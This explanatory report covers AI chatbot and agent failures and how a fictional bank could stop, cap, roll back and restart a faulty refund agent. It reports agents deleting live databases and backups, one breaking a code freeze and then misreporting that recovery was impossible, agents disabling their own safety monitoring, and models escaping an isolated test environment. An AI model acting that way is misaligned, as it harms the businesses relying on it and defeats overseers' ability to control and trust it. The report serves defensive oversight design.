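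The customer who received this email posted it on Reddit, where a company representative corrected it about three hours later. By then some customers had said they were cancelling, though how many did is unknown. *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations*, a Particle.news summary of press coverage, reports that the real cause was a software bug on slow connections. The company fixed it, apologised, promised refunds to affected users and began labelling AI-written replies.

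Requiring the assistant to cite a document for any policy it states would probably have stopped the email, because no document contained the policy. The invented answer could also have hidden the bug, since customers who believed the logouts were deliberate would have had no reason to report them as a fault. Counting support emails by topic might have alerted Cursor's staff to the bug before anyone asked Sam to explain the logouts.

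### A wrong address for a legal filing

A wrong answer can also mislead an organisation's own staff. In 2026 Inland Fireworks, a company in New South Wales, wanted to challenge official notices seizing A$80,000 worth of imported fireworks. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, the company asked ChatGPT how to file the application and received an email address that didn't exist. It sent the application there one day before the deadline.

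The commissioner who heard the case refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. The fireworks will be destroyed, at an estimated cost to the company of more than $100,000. This cost can't be attributed entirely to the chatbot, because the company might have lost its challenge anyway.

The missing control, copying the address from the commission's own website, would have taken little effort. A legal filing with a fixed deadline would score 3 for harm and 3 for difficulty of reversal on the bank's scales, and those scores alone would justify the check.

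### What each response changed

The organisations' responses covered most of the bank's ladder, and they differed in what happened to the next customer who asked.

| Response | Example | Can the next customer still get the wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | New York | Yes |
| Narrower topics | New York, Aesthetify | Less often, but some proper questions get no answer |
| Handover to a person | Virgin Money | Yes, if the assistant doesn't recognise that it needs help |
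| Temporary suspension | DPD, Aesthetify | Not while the assistant is off |
| Withdrawal | New York in 2026 | No, but the correct answers are gone too |

A warning label is the cheapest response, but it has done little to protect deployers in court. Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that customers could have checked the linked page. Aesthetify's argument that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles also failed.

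In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries it shows with search results. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, and that Google didn't correct them after a formal warning. Connor, in Deutsche Welle, adds that the judges saw nothing in the summary to tell readers it might be unreliable. A prominent warning might therefore help a company's defence in another case. Google, which is both provider and deployer here, said it would appeal.

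New York made visitors accept the chatbot's limits before they could use it, which was more honest than a line of small print. But a business owner who has to look up every answer elsewhere gains very little from using the chatbot.

Virgin Money's newer assistant, Redi, passes a customer to an employee if it can't answer the initial query, according to Fortune (2025). The bank's older chatbot had reprimanded a customer for typing the bank's own name, apparently because it classed "virgin" as an insult. This kind of handover helps when an assistant detects that it can't answer. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt or Cursor's customers, because the assistants they used answered without any sign of doubt. In such cases, something other than the assistant, such as a failed output check, has to trigger the handover.

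DPD could suspend its AI within hours partly because the rest of its chat service kept working. New York took almost two years to withdraw its chatbot, even though it had other websites with the same information. The city was probably less willing to act, because Mayor Adams wanted to improve the chatbot, while DPD's managers wanted to end an embarrassment. If the city had agreed before launch on what would trigger a suspension, Adams would have had less discretion to keep the chatbot running.

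The press has reported few cases in which monitoring caught a fault and the service continued. The best documented is Duke's correction of the wrongly added doses in its record-search tool. The closest case among public assistants is Trust Bank's chatbot. *Trust Bank cuts human support chats by 50% with Gen-AI chatbot* (Prabhudesai, 2026) relays the bank's figures, including a fall of about 40% in complaints within months. That is encouraging, but the figure comes from the bank, the article describes no fault that monitoring caught, and complaints could have fallen partly because customers had fewer people to complain to.

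### How a wrong answer becomes a case

Most wrong answers never become public, because the customer has to discover the mistake, keep a copy of the answer and care enough to pursue it. Moffatt had a screenshot and spent 15 months on a claim worth less than C$900. A customer who misses the bank's 30-day deadline because the assistant said 60 might give up on the £12.

Among the faults that become public, reporters favour those that are funny, alarming or easy to show in a picture. The Independent's *Delivery firm's AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* reports that the DPD customer's posts passed a million views. His first complaint, that the chatbot couldn't answer any queries, mattered more to people waiting for parcels but would be unlikely to have spread as widely.

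Collections of incidents are subject to the same selection. Mousicos (2023), in *AI Gone Wrong*, keeps a running list of errors that have "made the news". It has no section for April 2026, but that doesn't show that assistants made no errors that month. The OECD's incident monitor gathers its entries automatically from news sources, according to a note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, on Cursor. Details can also change between the original account and the entry. DPD reported an error "after" an update, but the AI-written summary in the OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes the swearing to the update.

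Articles repeat the same few cases, which makes them seem more numerous than they are. Coverage of New York's chatbot and of Cursor's both mention Air Canada's. Fortune quotes a security executive who lists Air Canada's among AI chatbots that hallucinate, though the airline never disclosed what kind of system it had.

Even a complete report of one failure doesn't show how often an assistant fails. The fictional bank's assistant writes 7.3 million answers a year, of which 73,000 would be wrong at a 1% fault rate and 730 at 0.01%. At either rate, the bank could get one humiliating headline a year or none.

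A case report cannot prove that a missing control would have worked. A grounding check might have caught the contradiction between Air Canada's chatbot and its website, but in tests such checks miss some faults, and the errors they stop never reach a tribunal. To learn whether a control helps, an organisation has to compare answers to similar questions with and without it.

A case shows that a particular failure can happen, which is enough to write a test for it. The bank could ask its own assistant whether a customer can claim a refund after the deadline, whether its mortgage advisers hold a qualification they lack, and why the app keeps logging the customer out, a problem that no document explains.

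## How systems are shut off, and what agent incidents show

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until the customer acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, so its mistakes accumulate for as long as it runs. If the fictional bank's refund agent goes wrong, staff have to stop it, find out what it has already done, and keep paying the refunds the bank owes.

### What each method leaves running

The bank has at least seven ways to stop some or all of the agent's work.

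| Method | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature | New requests from customers | Requests that the agent has already accepted |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Faults that the latest change introduced | The agent, with any older faults |
| Block calls to the model | New decisions by the model | Ordinary software that carries out earlier decisions |
| Revoke credentials (the agent's logins and access keys) | New access with those credentials | In some systems, sessions that are already open |
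| Freeze tools | The chosen actions, such as payments | The agent's conversations, including promises of refunds |
| Isolate the network | Traffic to and from the agent's machines | Programs on those machines, and jobs the agent started elsewhere |
| End queued work | Jobs that haven't started | Payments that have already left the bank |

If the duty manager switches off the refund page while 40 requests are queued, the agent will still pay those 40, even though it seems to have stopped because no new requests arrive. If she freezes the payment tool instead, no more money leaves, whatever the model writes. She can then cancel the queue and switch off the page, so that customers don't hear that a refund is on its way when it isn't.

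Isolating the network is a more drastic step, for when an agent has reached systems it shouldn't or may be under an outsider's control. It can also cut staff off from the evidence, so the bank should already be copying the logs somewhere else.

Rollback works well when the fault began with a change the bank made, such as a new line in the standing instructions, but it's no use against a fault that was there all along. The bank also can't return to a model that its provider has retired.

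### How far an agent gets before it stops

On a normal day, the refund agent might pay 100 refunds. Each takes four actions: finding the charge, checking the policy, paying the customer and writing to her. A fault could set the agent working without a pause, at 30 actions a minute. If staff take ten minutes to detect the fault, five to decide what to do and one to stop the agent, it completes 16 × 30 = 480 actions before it stops. That is 120 refunds, or £6,000 if each is for £50 and nothing else limits them.

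| Arrangement | Actions before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes to detect, five to decide, one to stop | 480 |
| The manager decides in one minute | 360 |
| An alarm sounds after two minutes | 240 |
| Both improvements | 120 |
| Software allows 100 actions an hour | 100 |

The cap takes effect after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, more than six minutes before anyone notices the fault, and limits the loss to 25 refunds, or £1,250. The agent normally takes about 17 actions an hour, so the cap would rarely interrupt it when it is working properly.

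The bank's £2,000 daily limit on refunds would also stop the payments, after 160 actions. But a limit on money would not stop an agent that sends hundreds of wrong messages, so the bank needs a cap on actions as well. The software also has to count the actions of all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate caps could take 1,000 actions in an hour. And if a manager raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it, just as people approve most permission requests, the cap will only slow the agent down.

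Some agents work too fast for a person to prevent serious damage. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, describes a programming agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a person who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost several thousand files, while a cap of 100 deletions would have limited the loss to 100.

A cap on the number of actions an agent can take won't prevent damage that takes only one action, such as deleting a whole database. The bank should block such actions, require a person to approve them, or delay their effect.

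Detection can also take far longer than ten minutes. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases of its models entering other organisations' live systems without permission, and that one case went undetected for months. An agent that takes one wrong action an hour would take 2,160 in 90 days. Experts quoted in O'Flaherty's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (2026) think agents could be doing similar things inside businesses that haven't noticed. This is speculation, but a business can't rule it out unless it records its agents' actions.

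### What US banks are changing

Several large and mid-sized US banks are tightening controls on their AI agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026). They are responding to incidents at technology firms, above all one in July 2026. During a security test, experimental OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several banks then set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

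One of the measures is a limit on how long an agent can keep working, which has much the same effect as a cap on actions. At 30 actions a minute, an agent that has to stop after five minutes can take at most 150. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, adds that banks are limiting how much work an agent can do, partly to save money.

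The banks are restricting agents' credentials and managing them through the same programmes that control employees' access. If the refund agent shared a clerk's login, revoking it would lock out the clerk too, and the log wouldn't show which of them had made a payment. Banks are therefore also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials.

The banks are also limiting what agents can reach, by separating them more firmly from critical systems and by keeping test environments apart from the systems they use for daily business. These limits protect a bank even if nobody shuts the agent down.

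Some banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Identifying those processes matters because disconnecting an agent at noon wouldn't cancel a job it had scheduled for midnight. Banks are also testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews so that this work can continue during a shutdown.

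The Reuters story relies on unnamed sources. Four described the limits on access, but only one mentioned the limits on running time and the plans for operating after a shutdown. The story doesn't name the banks or give a failure rate, so it is good evidence of what some banks are worried about but weaker evidence of what most have done. The News International reports that no bank has so far suffered an incident of this kind, which is reassuring but also means the new controls haven't been tested in a real one.

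Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the OCC, told Reuters that banks are also putting more emphasis on monitoring agents after deployment. One source said the Hugging Face incident had also made banks more hesitant to adopt the newest models. Delaying a new model avoids its unknown faults but means working with the old model's known faults for longer.

In a survey of 230 respondents by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services to banks, 37.83% said they were least prepared to report an AI failure to regulators, and another 34.35% (79 people) chose kill-switch protocols. The headline of Crosman (2026), *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, combines the two groups. The survey shows that many bankers are worried about shutting AI off, but not how many banks could do it. Some of the 79 may have a weak protocol rather than none, and some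 of those who chose reporting may have no kill switch either.

Blocking an outside agent is a simpler decision for a bank than blocking its own. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that unvetted agents were reaching customers' accounts at US banks. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or blocked such agents. The banks say it is hard to tell what the customer authorised from what a rogue agent did. A bank can refuse an outside agent without interrupting its own work, whereas if it blocks its own refund agent, it still has refunds to pay. However, a customer who relies on an outside agent to pay her bills loses that service when the bank blocks it.

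### Stopping an agent does not undo its work

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* records that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in a test environment. It had an access key with broad permissions, and also deleted the backups, which were stored with the database on the servers of Railway, a cloud company. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds that the service was down for 30 hours.

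A stop button would not have helped by then, because the agent had already finished. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding its customers' reservations by hand from payment records, calendars and emails, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. It expected this to take weeks. Railway's first messages had suggested that it couldn't recover the data, but it later did, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

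Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that customers who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to cancel, but deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both (Railway, 2026). With that delay, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion at any time within 48 hours. A company that needs to erase someone's personal data has to wait two more days, but for most deletions the delay is a minor drawback.

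In a similar case in July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software with AI, deleted data from a live database belonging to a user, Lemkin, during a "code freeze" meant to prevent changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand, Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

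In both cases, the first account of what could be recovered was wrong. Staff at the bank should therefore try the recovery process themselves before accepting that data has gone, rather than rely on the agent's account. Recovery isn't always possible, however. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show can't air.

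These case reports show which precautions would have limited the damage. PocketOS needed a backup that the agent's access key couldn't reach, and both companies needed a barrier between test and live data. Like other case reports, these can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

The bank would have to deal with its 480 actions one type at a time. Finding a charge and checking the policy change nothing, so it can ignore those 240 actions. It can correct the 120 messages by sending new ones. If it holds refunds overnight, it can cancel all 120 payments before morning. If it doesn't hold them, it has to ask customers to return the money or accept the loss.

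To undo an agent's changes to its accounts, a bank shouldn't simply restore last night's copy, because that would also erase the day's salaries and card payments. Nor would it bring back money that had left the bank. The log has to show exactly which changes the agent made, so that staff can reverse them without undoing anyone else's.

### Controls that the agent cannot change

ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, in two cases OpenAI described in October, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The bank should therefore keep its caps, logs and shut-off outside the agent's permissions, because a cap that an agent can edit doesn't really limit it.

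For the refund agent, this means only a few named people can change the cap in the payments software. The agent can add entries to its log but can't alter or delete them. The shut-off also has to run on separate machines, or a fault that overloads the agent's servers could block the order to stop. Reuters' sources say US banks are applying the same principle by keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach.

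These precautions also help when the agent works properly but the wrong person is using it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Record. After months of preparation, they had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new part of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

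If Segal is right, stopping AI tools wouldn't have removed the other weaknesses. But the case is a reason to treat an internal tool as something an outsider might control. The duty manager should be able to cut it off even when its instructions seem to come from an authorised colleague. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually irreversible, so limiting what such a tool can reach in advance is more useful than stopping it quickly after a theft.

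### Who may order a stop

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that a kill switch works only if a named person can use it, clear conditions trigger the decision, and someone is responsible for explaining the failure to the regulator. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which has an interest in selling banks help with this, but the delay calculation supports their point, because the agent can take another 30 actions during every minute of discussion.

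A single named person may be asleep or on a plane, so the bank could let several people stop the refund agent, including the duty manager and the security team, but let only its owner restart it. Stopping it by mistake for an hour delays about four refunds on an ordinary day. During a real fault, waiting five minutes for the owner's permission could allow 150 more actions, or about 37 refunds. Because a late stop can do much more harm than a mistaken one, the bank should make the agent easy to stop and assure staff that nobody will get into trouble for an honest false alarm.

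The bank's alarms already have agreed triggers, and some can remove the wait altogether by pausing the agent automatically. This works best for conditions that should never occur in normal work, such as a refund to an account that isn't the customer's, the use of an employee's login, or a gap in the log. An unusual number of refunds is more ambiguous, because the bank may have overcharged a thousand people that morning. For an alarm like that, the software could pause payments for 15 minutes while the manager checks a few cases.

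Automatic stops need more caution when the fallback is poor. A false alarm that pauses refunds is a nuisance, but one that switches off fraud detection could let fraudulent payments through.

The bank may not have the authority to take an AI system offline, in which case it can't give that authority to anyone. Duffus and May point out that banks generally get their AI from other companies, so this power often lies with the vendor. Older software contracts typically don't grant it to the bank. Duffus and May recommend contract terms that require prompt notice of incidents and model changes, and a duty to pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI. The bank can still revoke credentials it issued, which would keep a vendor's agent out of its payments system. But that wouldn't stop the same vendor's agent from phoning customers about overdue debts.

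### Keeping the work going

Duffus and May argue that if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it, "then the kill switch exists only on paper". The bank could fall back on manual work, a simpler set of fixed rules, a reduced service or another system.

Two clerks who can each handle 50 refunds a day could replace the refund agent at a cost of £240 a day. If only one is available, the queue grows by 50 customers a day and reaches 150 after three days. The bank could have the clerk handle refunds above £20 first, or use software that doesn't rely on an AI model to refund obvious duplicate charges.

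Manual skills fade when nobody uses them. A year after the launch, one of the two clerks may have left, and the other may have lost access to the refund screen because she never opened it. The bank could have clerks handle ten of its 100 daily refunds, chosen at random. This would take a fifth of one clerk's day and give the bank human decisions to compare with the agent's. Managers may see this as waste, especially if the clerk is slower, so the approval should state why clerks handle those refunds.

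Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause new errors. Suppose the manager stops the agent after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment. A clerk sees the claim listed as unpaid and pays it again. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference and rejecting a second payment with the same one. The manager could also let the agent finish its current refund and take no new ones, which takes about eight seconds at 30 actions a minute. She shouldn't wait if the agent is paying the wrong people or someone may have hijacked it.

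The stakes are higher for loans. A lending agent that stops between approving a mortgage and releasing the money could leave a family unable to complete their house purchase that afternoon. Staff would need a list of every application in progress and the authority to finish the urgent ones by hand.

Shutting off a fraud detection agent raises another difficulty, because payments keep arriving. The bank could let them all through unchecked, hold them all, or hold only large payments to new recipients. The last option would delay fewer customers than holding everything, but some smaller frauds would get through. The bank should choose before launch, since a manager is unlikely to choose well during an incident.

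Only a drill will show whether all this works. The bank could use test accounts to plant a fault, without telling the duty manager when, and time how long she takes to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. Someone would then check the queue, open sessions and scheduled jobs for work that is still running, while the clerks handle real refunds for an hour.

Drill results may differ greatly from the plan. If the manager spends 25 minutes trying to reach the owner instead of five deciding herself, the delay grows from 16 minutes to 36, and the damage from 480 actions to 1,080. Drills cost money and briefly inconvenience customers, so quarterly ones might be enough for the refund agent, with an extra one whenever the duty managers change. The drill records should also interest regulators. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that US and European regulators are examining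 banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions.

### A narrow suspension or a full stop

If the refund agent pays a few customers twice, the bank could freeze the refund tool and leave the fee assistant running. Such a narrow suspension is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Two clerks can replace the refund agent, while replacing the assistant as well would take another 250 clerks and £30,000 a day. Customers can also still find out at 3 a.m. how to block a stolen card.

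Managers are also more willing to act early when the step disrupts little. If their only option is to shut off everything, they may spend an hour looking for proof while the faulty payments continue. New York left its business chatbot running for 22 months after reporters exposed its unlawful advice. The city might have acted sooner if it could have switched off only the answers about employment and housing law.

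Staff need to know how far a fault extends before they can rely on suspending a single tool. In TechTarget's article, the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it with further actions based on it. By the time anyone notices the double payments, the agent may also have changed account records that the fee assistant relies on. If the two systems share a login, a set of documents or a model, suspending only one of them may leave the cause in place.

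A full stop is therefore most justified when the bank doesn't know what happened, when someone may have hijacked the agent, or when logs are missing. It also preserves evidence, because the agent can no longer change the records that investigators need.

Suppose the fault might extend beyond refunds and lead to a leak of customer records that would cost the bank £500,000. A full day's stop costs roughly £30,000 more than a narrow suspension, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 6% chance of preventing the leak. At the same rate, a one-hour stop costs £1,250 more and is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.25%. These figures assume that 250 clerks are available at short notice. If they aren't, stopping the system would leave 20,000 customers a day without answers, and some of them will need help urgently.

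The arithmetic supports briefly shutting down the whole system when staff are unsure what is wrong, then reopening it gradually as they rule out causes. The bank could bring back general questions about fees within the hour, questions that use customers' records once someone has checked those records, and refunds last. When staff already understand the fault, such as a wrong deadline in one document, a full shutdown would needlessly cut off customers asking about something else.

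### Conditions for restarting

An agent that has been off for two days builds up a backlog, and the pressure to restart it grows. The bank should agree the conditions in advance:

- Staff know the cause and can reproduce the fault in a test copy.
- They have accounted for everything the agent did after the fault began.
- The fix works, and so do the cap, the alarm and the shut-off.
- Someone who didn't build the fix approves the restart.

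The fix changes the system, so it should trigger a review like any other change. In Daly's article, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA wants auditors to test the whole sequence of an agent's actions, including unexpected paths, because each step can look correct even when the sequence is wrong. For example, the refund agent might check that a charge qualifies, wait while a clerk refunds it, and then refund it again.

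The bank could restart the agent with 5% of customers, a cap of 20 actions an hour and new credentials in case someone copied the old ones. At that cap it can pay only five refunds an hour, so the clerks would have to stay on for a while.

Sometimes staff can't reproduce the fault. If it appeared in about one refund in 100, they would need about 300 tests without an error to be fairly confident it had gone, and the tests would have to resemble the original cases. Until then, the agent could prepare refunds but not pay them. A clerk would work out each refund from the customer's records before seeing the agent's version, and the bank could count how often the two differ.
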